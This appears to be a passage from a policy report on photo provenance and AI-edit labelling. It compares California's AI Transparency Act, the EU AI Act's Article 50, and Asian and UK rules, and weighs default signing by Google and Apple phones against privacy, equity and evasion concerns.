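The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. A Content Credential alone probably would not meet this standard, since Android Authority's reporter deleted one with a free program. A provider that adds a watermark has a stronger case that it complies. SB 1000 dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible label, but providers must still offer a free tool that checks for their own disclosures.

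### Platforms in California from January 2027

The rules for platforms cover social media, file-sharing services, search engines and "mass messaging" services with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts as "mass messaging" if people can send content to more than 100 users at once. WhatsApp probably does, because its groups can have more than 1,000 members.

GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 1 January 2027 a large platform must:

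- **Detect** whether a file has provenance data.
- **Show** whether that data identifies the content as coming from a capture device, or as generated or "substantially altered" by AI. The interface must also name the device or AI system and indicate whether the file has a digital signature.
- **Let users inspect** the data on the platform, through a link or by downloading it.
- **Not knowingly strip** the data or a digital signature, as far as this is technically feasible, from content that people upload or download.

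The second duty also applies to unedited photos, so if somebody posts one from a Pixel 10, the platform will have to indicate that a camera captured it. Few platforms do this now. The erased passer-by is a harder case because the Act defines "minor modification" but not "substantially altered", so a platform could decide that removing one distant pedestrian is not substantial.

A platform that resizes photos may argue against the ban on stripping that it is not feasible to keep a valid record for a resized photo, but this argument is weaker because the platform has the option of signing a new manifest. Since the ban applies to platforms that act "knowingly", a platform could also argue that it didn't know what its software does, but that would be hard to claim if it had read the published audits.

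The Act does not require platforms to keep or display personal information, so they can continue to remove names and home coordinates. It also does not require them to handle records that do not follow a widely adopted standard, or to detect AI images that arrive without a record. Anyone who deletes the record before uploading a photo therefore avoids these rules.

### What the EU requires of AI tools

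Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark. The best guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although these are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute.

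A phone maker that offers AI editing under its own name is a provider, even if the tool is free. The marking duty does not cover recordings of the physical world that AI has neither generated nor manipulated, so EU law does not require a capture record on an ordinary photo. Providers also do not have to keep a full history of edits.

The Act exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing", and those that do not substantially alter the original or its meaning. If a tool does both exempt and non-exempt work, the provider has to mark only the substantial changes. The table applies this rule and California's to edits made with generative AI.

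| AI edit to the street photo | Must the tool mark it in the EU? | Must the tool mark it in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the picture | No, unless the change is extreme enough to alter the meaning | No |
| Remove a spot caused by dust on the lens | No | Probably, because object removal is not on the exempt list |
| Erase a passer-by | Yes, if this changes the picture's meaning and substance | Yes |
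| Add a friend who was not there | Yes, in almost every case | Yes |

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules, who called them "aligned" with California's. The chairs said this before SB 1000 added the list of minor modifications. The two sets of rules now differ, as the dust spot example shows.

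The Commission softened its position on edits like removing the passer-by. Its May draft treated object removal as a substantive change that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington. The final guidelines require a mark only where a removal, replacement or insertion changes the content's meaning. That test is closer to what viewers care about, but software cannot reliably apply this or any other rule about the event shown. Phone makers would be safest marking every generative removal, which the law permits.

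The EU's detection duty also depends on viewers choosing to check. Article 50 requires the information to reach people by the time of "first exposure". For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to verify the content, so a provider can comply even if hardly anyone does.

### Who has to tell the viewer

The "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the AI system, has a separate duty. A deployer who generates or manipulates a deepfake must disclose this in a way people can perceive without special tools or extra steps, so the phone maker's hidden mark does not satisfy the duty.

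The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The Commission says that removing a passer-by from the background, for example, may be too minor an edit to count, but warns that substantially editing the background of a journalistic picture may count. Adding a person to a news photo would almost certainly count.

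Private individuals do not have to disclose AI edits. If the phone's owner adds an absent friend to the street photo and posts it for fun, the phone maker must mark the file, but the owner does not have to disclose the edit, even on social media. A newspaper that made and published the same edit would need to add a visible label. So would an influencer who regularly earns money from posting, because the Commission treats that as professional activity. Samsung's unfinished setting for hiding its visible mark would fit this division, since it leaves any legal duty to label with the owner.

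Platforms have neither duty when they only distribute other people's pictures. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require it. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent labels on deceptive images as one possible measure. That gives regulators some leverage, but much less directly than California's ban on stripping marks.

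### The December deadline and the code of practice

The EU gave providers of AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 extra time, until 2 December, to start marking output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers of newer systems had to comply from August, as did anyone publishing deepfakes. The extension came from an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

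The extension gave Apple's older editing tools until 2 December to carry a compliant mark. That deadline has passed, and the SynthID update Apple promised is due by the end of the year. Apple released its Extend tool with iOS 27 in September, so the extension never applied to Extend if regulators regard it as a new system. It is unclear whether regulators would consider Apple's existing AI metadata sufficient.

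Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Under the code, they mark content with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and can add fingerprinting or logging, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code includes both marks because no single technique meets all the Act's requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) argues that no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata.

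By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The list from the European Commission (2026) includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Lenovo, which owns the phone maker Motorola. Apple and Samsung are not on it. They can comply in other ways, but they must show that their methods are adequate and can expect more questions from regulators.

### Phone edits in Asia and the UK

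China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover many phone edits. A company that offers an AI service to the public must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and must add a visible one if the service can generate or significantly alter realistic content. Platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers, and users must declare AI content when they post it. Because the rules address online services, they apply less clearly to an editing tool that works entirely on the phone.

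India has required labels and embedded metadata on realistic synthetic content since 20 February 2026. Its rules exempt good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, if the edit does not misrepresent the content. The rules would probably cover using an online tool to add a friend to a photo. But they apply to "intermediaries", such as platforms and online services, so an offline phone feature may again fall outside them.

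South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies that supply generative AI to label its output. The requirement should cover a phone maker's editing tools, but a phone owner who uses them doesn't have to label the results. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

The UK has no general requirement to label AI edits. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI that also asked about labelling AI output, but it has not imposed a labelling requirement that would apply to phones.

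### Penalties and the next deadlines

| | Duties in December 2026 | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer** | None for private photos under the EU or California rules. Anyone using AI professionally in the EU must disclose deepfakes. | None |
| **Phone maker** | Mark substantial AI edits in the EU and all but minor ones in California, and provide a way to detect the marks | 1 January 2028: embed capture information by default in new devices for California |
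| **Large platform** | No direct duty under Article 50 to keep other people's marks. California's platform rules have not started. | 1 January 2027: detect and show provenance data in California, let users inspect it and stop knowingly stripping it |

A company that breaks California's Act is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single fault lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, a trivial sum for a large platform. If a court also counted each photo as a violation, stripping the records from a million photos would cost $5 billion. The Act does not specify whether photos should be counted this way. Only the state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for the penalty, so a photographer whose record disappears cannot.

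The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the responsible national authority.

No regulator appears to have announced a fine or lawsuit under either law over a photo's provenance record. AI Law Wiki's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) listed no major court challenge to the Act as of 9 May, but none of the Act's duties applied then. In the EU, the marking duty has covered older editing tools for only three days.

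## Should recording be on by default, and for which photos?

From 2028, California's law will answer part of this question for new cameras sold there. Elsewhere, manufacturers choose whether their cameras make a record, and most owners will probably keep the default setting.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019), the main meta-analysis of defaults, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, people with two options choose the preselected one 27 percent more on average. An effect of this size could mean that 63% of people choose an option when it is the default and 37% when the alternative is.

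The effect of defaults varies a lot, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found it smaller and less consistent than early studies did. In one early study, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, and 50% when it was not. In another, on organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

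A phone could instead ask during setup whether to sign photos. Judging by the 79% figure, this might produce nearly as many signed photos as automatic signing, with the owner's consent. But many people already have a view on organ donation, whereas few phone buyers have heard of Content Credentials, so many would probably tap whichever button finished setup fastest.

A default may influence people more on a camera than on a pension form, because employees at least see the choice on the form. Someone who never opens the camera settings may not know they have a choice.

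Nobody knows in advance which photo will be disputed. Somebody who photographs friends outside a bar may find out a week later that the background shows an arrest. The phone could sign the file then, but the signature would prove only that the file existed by that date, not that the sensor had recorded the scene a week earlier.

### The case for each design

Google's argument for signing every photo rests on the implied truth effect, in which labelling only some images makes people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Lynch and Hanna criticise the many legislative efforts that require labels only on synthetic media. Experiments with images suggest that the effect is small, which makes it a fairly weak reason to sign every photo. A better reason is that no one can predict which photos will be disputed. Lynch and Hanna also acknowledge that Content Credentials need widespread adoption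 to reach their full potential.

Apple says in its security post that looking realistic is no longer enough when a photo's essential role is "to prove that something actually happened". It sets three requirements: the reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured, the system must withstand attacks, and outsiders must not be able to tell whether two reference images came from the same device. Apple believes no other commercial system meets all three.

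These requirements explain why Apple's proof is strong, but not why owners should have to ask for it. One practical reason could be storage. The iPhone 18 Pro's main camera has 48 million pixels. At 12 bits per pixel, an uncompressed digital negative would need 72 megabytes, and taking 20 photos a day would fill the cheapest model's 256 gigabytes in about six months. Apple's real files may be much smaller, but keeping raw data for every photo would still use far more space than adding a signature to a JPEG.

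A phone could reduce the problem by keeping every negative for 30 days and then deleting it. On the same assumptions, this would take about 43 gigabytes. It would protect a bystander who learned within a month that a photo mattered. But it would also leave an unalterable copy of everything the owner had recently photographed on a phone that somebody could seize.

Marking only AI edits gives viewers a specific warning and adds nothing to ordinary photos. Manufacturers can also bring it to older phones with a software update, as Samsung did. But Google's *Determining trustworthiness through provenance and context* points out that an image without AI may still be out of context or made with ordinary editing software. Neither kind of image would have an AI mark. Marking only AI edits also doesn't help someone who needs to prove that an untouched photo is real.

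### A record in the file or a label on the screen

Someone can support recording by default but oppose labeling by default, because a label affects how everyone who notices it sees the photo, while the record goes unseen in the file until somebody needs it.

Recording too little is also harder to correct than labelling too little. A platform that decides next year that it should have labelled more photos can still label the old ones if their records have survived, but nobody can make a capture record later if the camera never made one. This is a reason to record more information than anyone currently displays.

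The main objection to visible labels is that they can stigmatise harmless edits. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* argues that a blunt notice such as "some AI was used" groups legitimate uses with bad ones. Its examples are people who use AI to write, such as non-native speakers of English and some disabled people. Similarly, a photographer with a hand tremor might use AI to sharpen a blurred picture of a grandchild, and a label could make relatives wonder whether the child was really there.

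A more specific label, such as "sharpened with AI" or "person removed", might help. But many viewers would still treat any mention of AI as a warning, as participants in the labelling experiments tended to do. A safer default would be to record the edit, let viewers open the details, and keep prominent labels for AI edits that could mislead people about a public event. The phone can't reliably judge which edits those are, so the publisher or platform would usually have to decide.

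### Privacy and surveillance

A default that works because people ignore it can also expose them without their knowledge. In a WITNESS scenario quoted by Techdirt, a documentary filmmaker's editing software attaches her account details to every file by default. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened.

WITNESS (2021) argued that tools for recording provenance should be optional and should not depend on identity. C2PA calls its specifications "opt-in", and under its user-experience guidance, software should get clear consent before it starts collecting data. The World Privacy Forum warns that products could override such guidance. The Pixel 10 signs photos from the start and has no documented off switch, so it gives owners less choice than WITNESS wanted.

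Google says a Pixel record does not identify the owner. Each photo has its own key and certificate, and Google says its certificate servers do not log internet addresses or other information that could connect a certificate to a person.

Apple protects the photographer in nearly the opposite way, by putting the same signature on every reference image. This also prevents outsiders from using signatures to link two photos. In a passage quoted on Michael Tsai's blog, Apple says it wanted to avoid "even implicit public association" between photos from the same sensor.

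Google and Apple differ mainly in what they receive. Google doesn't need the picture to issue a certificate, while Apple's servers need the raw image and the sensor's hardware identifiers to develop a reference image. InfoQ reports that developers have objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

 

Apple replies that even its own staff can't see the image on its servers. An owner who never develops a negative doesn't have to upload the picture.

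Even an anonymous signature reveals something about the photographer. A Pixel 10 record shows that the photographer used that phone, which would narrow a crowd of 300 to about three people if 1% of people carried one. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, as quoted by Techdirt, describes a similar danger. If a human-rights organisation removes its name from conflict footage but signs it with an uncommon tool that it has used openly elsewhere, a government can work out who filmed it.

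This risk is an argument for signing by default. The more people produce the same kind of signature, the less it reveals about any one of them. If signing is opt-in, a signature also reveals that the photographer chose to use it, which could look suspicious to a police officer searching their phone.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who wants to show an affiliation with a news agency such as Reuters without revealing their name. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then force it to do so. A phone's default signature cannot show that affiliation, so the agency would need a separate system.

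The hardest objection to answer is that governments could misuse the system later. WITNESS warns that a government could make journalists register their identities before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications. Google's and Apple's current designs would not satisfy such a law, but either company could change its software under pressure. It would help if owners could turn recording off or share a copy without the record, and if the default record left out names and locations. None of these measures would protect people from a law that banned unsigned photos.

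Viewers face a privacy risk too. If an app contacts a remote server to check a photo, the server may log the viewer's internet address and the time. An app could avoid much of this risk by checking the photo's signature on the phone itself, using a stored trust list.

### Photos from older phones

Signing by default could hurt people whose phones don't sign, because others may dismiss their photos. Not everyone can afford a newer phone, and some people who have one will have good reasons to turn signing off. C2PA warns against dismissing photos without records, and says this warning may be especially relevant if its standard becomes widespread. Its *Due Diligence Actions* connects the problem with "forced association", meaning that people have to use a technology or accept surveillance to take part in society.

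The risk grows as signing becomes more common. Suppose 98% of fakes have no capture record. In a country where 95% of genuine photos have one, a missing record multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by about 20 (98% divided by 5%). In a country where only 10% of genuine photos have one, it multiplies the odds by only 1.09 (98% divided by 90%).

If 1% of photos were fake in both countries, an unsigned photo would have about a 17% chance of being fake in the first country and a 1.1% chance in the second. Most unsigned photos would be genuine even in the first country, and a viewer there who judged unsigned photos from the second by local standards would be far too suspicious of them.

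Newsrooms will face this problem in their own publications. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report based on a workshop with journalists and technologists, notes that news organisations sometimes choose devices without C2PA support for photographers they send into hostile places, because they fear surveillance. Those pictures would appear as unverified next to signed ones, even though the photographers may have taken the greater risk.

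Opt-in signing reduces this problem mainly by keeping signed photos rare. Default signing cannot avoid it entirely, because viewers can learn something from a missing record only when most genuine photos have one. Companies can limit the harm by adding signing to older phones where possible and by not hiding or demoting unsigned photos. In a 2025 post, WITNESS expected that a significant share of online content would always lack traceable provenance, so platforms will always need a fair way to treat it.

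### Dependence on a few companies

A photographer who relies on signed photos also relies on the companies that make the system work. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes C2PA as a coalition of mainly technology and news media companies, and recommends that such bodies make human rights and civil society participation part of how they work. Schellmann and colleagues warn that large technology companies may not always share newsrooms' interests, and that companies could withdraw support or change their products.

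One news organisation told Schellmann and colleagues that its software for importing photos, made by a smaller supplier, had removed the C2PA records until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. The records now survive inside the newsroom, but readers never receive them because the publishing system still doesn't support them.

An open standard reduces this dependence because people can check a signature with another company's software. If Google stopped issuing certificates, Pixels could no longer add trusted signatures to new photos, but people could still check old photos that had trusted timestamps. Apple's system depends more heavily on one company, because owners could no longer turn their saved negatives into reference images if Apple closed its developing service.

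### Evasion and the liar's dividend

Anyone can delete a record. Deleting an AI mark helps a deceptive person, but deleting a capture record removes evidence that would have supported the photo, so default signing gives people a reason to keep their records. A deceptive person can still post an unsigned photo, and this will work as long as viewers are used to seeing them.

Honest photographers have the opposite problem, because other people can dismiss their evidence. Schellmann and colleagues say that dismissing a genuine report as fake has become "nearly free". Many people are ready to believe such a claim. Google cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 62% of respondents worldwide were concerned about what is real or fake in online news.

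A capture record makes such a denial harder to sustain, but signing also creates a new excuse, that a real photo would have a record. That claim is weak while few cameras sign photos, but it becomes more persuasive as more do. It could also succeed against a signed photo if a platform has removed the record from the copy people are sharing. The owner can then produce the signed original, but someone whose older phone doesn't sign photos has no record to show. Signing may therefore shift the liar's dividend towards photos taken by people who can't afford newer devices.

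Records of AI edits can give officials another excuse to dismiss a real photo. If a bystander uses AI to brighten a dark photo of an assault, an official could point to "Edited with AI tools" and dismiss the whole picture. The bystander's best protection would be the signed, unedited original. No study seems to have tested whether showing the original changes the public's mind after an official denial.

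### How often would a record inform a viewer?

For a record to inform someone who sees a photo online, the camera has to sign the photo, the platform has to preserve the information, the platform has to show some indication of it, and the viewer has to notice and understand it. The proportion of views in which all four happen is the product of the shares that pass each step, with each share measured only among the photos or viewers that passed the previous step.

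| Step | Share | Where the figure comes from | Largest possible gain from improving only this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the photo | 1% | Assumption | 100 times |
| The platform keeps and shows the information | 33% | Indicator's first audit, which tested AI files instead of camera photos | 3 times |
| The viewer notices and opens it | 0.25% | Chrome users who opened the site-information panel | 400 times |
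| The viewer understands it | 50% | Assumption | 2 times |

The result is 0.01 × 0.33 × 0.0025 × 0.5, or about four views in a million. The biggest limit is how rarely viewers notice the record. If every camera signed every photo and nothing else changed, the record would still inform the viewer in only about four views in 10,000.

Automatic notices could help about as much. If apps displayed them and 30% of viewers noticed, the information would reach viewers in about five views in 10,000, even with only 1% of photos signed. With both changes, it would reach them in about 5% of views. The share of viewers who notice would still be the smallest factor, slightly below the platforms' 33%. If every platform kept and showed the information, it would reach viewers in 15% of views.

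These figures are rough, particularly because the Chrome study was about websites. But noticing would still be the limiting step even if people opened photo records three times as often as Chrome users opened the panel.

The calculation favours marking AI edits in one respect, because Pixel and Galaxy phones already record close to 100% of the edits people make with the phones' main AI tools. But so few people notice the marks that their effect is still severely limited.

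### When one photo matters

The same calculation is misleading for a single disputed photo whose owner still has the original. The owner can send the file directly to a newsroom, so it does not matter that a social platform removed the record. An editor there is already looking for evidence and can ask an expert to interpret the record. Everyone who reads the resulting article can then benefit from one check, although they have to trust the newsroom.

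An owner can produce a signed original only if the phone signed the photo and the owner kept the file unchanged. If 90% of owners still had the original, a Pixel 10 owner would have about a 90% chance of producing a signed one. If iPhone 18 Pro owners used Reference mode for one photo in 200, their chance would be about 0.45%. The iPhone owners' chance would be higher if they expected trouble, such as at a protest, and lower if they just came across an incident.

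When many people photograph an event, there may be a signed photo even if few phones sign automatically. If 50 people take photos and each has a 1% chance of using a phone that signs automatically, there is about a 40% chance of at least one signed photo. At 10% each, the chance is over 99%. With only one witness, it would be just 1% or 10%. A signed photo could also support unsigned ones taken from other angles, provided they show the same moment.

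### A holiday photo and a photo of police violence

The table compares the designs in two cases: a holiday photo from which the owner has erased a stranger, and a bystander's photo of police violence that officials call fake.

| Design | Holiday photo | Photo of police violence |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign every photo** | The record shows a camera capture and an AI edit. | The bystander can produce a signed original without having planned to. |
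| **Opt-in proof** | The owner probably has no reference image. If there is one, it still shows the stranger. | The bystander has strong proof if Reference mode was on, and no reference image if it was off. |
| **Mark only AI edits** | The record shows the AI edit. | An untouched photo has no record to support it. |

Recording the AI edit is probably enough for the holiday photo. Relatives looking through an album rarely need proof that a camera captured the beach, and a large label would make a harmless change seem important. A full capture history could also include an old thumbnail that still shows the stranger, who may prefer not to be in someone else's album.

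Signing by default has a clear advantage for the photo of police violence. The bystander had no time to change a setting, and officials questioned the picture only after it spread. If the phone was a Pixel 10, the bystander can give the original to a journalist, who can confirm that the file has not changed since Pixel Camera signed it. Officials would then need a more specific explanation than "AI made it".

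If the bystander happened to use Apple's Reference mode, the evidence would be stronger against claims that someone had altered the picture inside the phone, and it would establish the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken. The ideal phone for this case would combine Apple's protection at the sensor with Google's automatic recording, but no phone maker appears to offer both.

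A phone that marks only AI edits would give the journalist much less evidence. If someone claimed that the missing record was suspicious, an expert could explain that ordinary photos from that phone never have one. But the journalist would still have to show that the photo was genuine, using witnesses, other pictures and the phone itself.

The bystander may also want to protect someone in the picture, such as a child standing behind the officer. Erasing the child with AI would add an AI edit to the record, which officials could use to discredit the photo. Apple's reference image would show exactly what had changed, but it would also reveal the child. It would be safer to publish the edited copy and let a trusted journalist or court examine the original privately.
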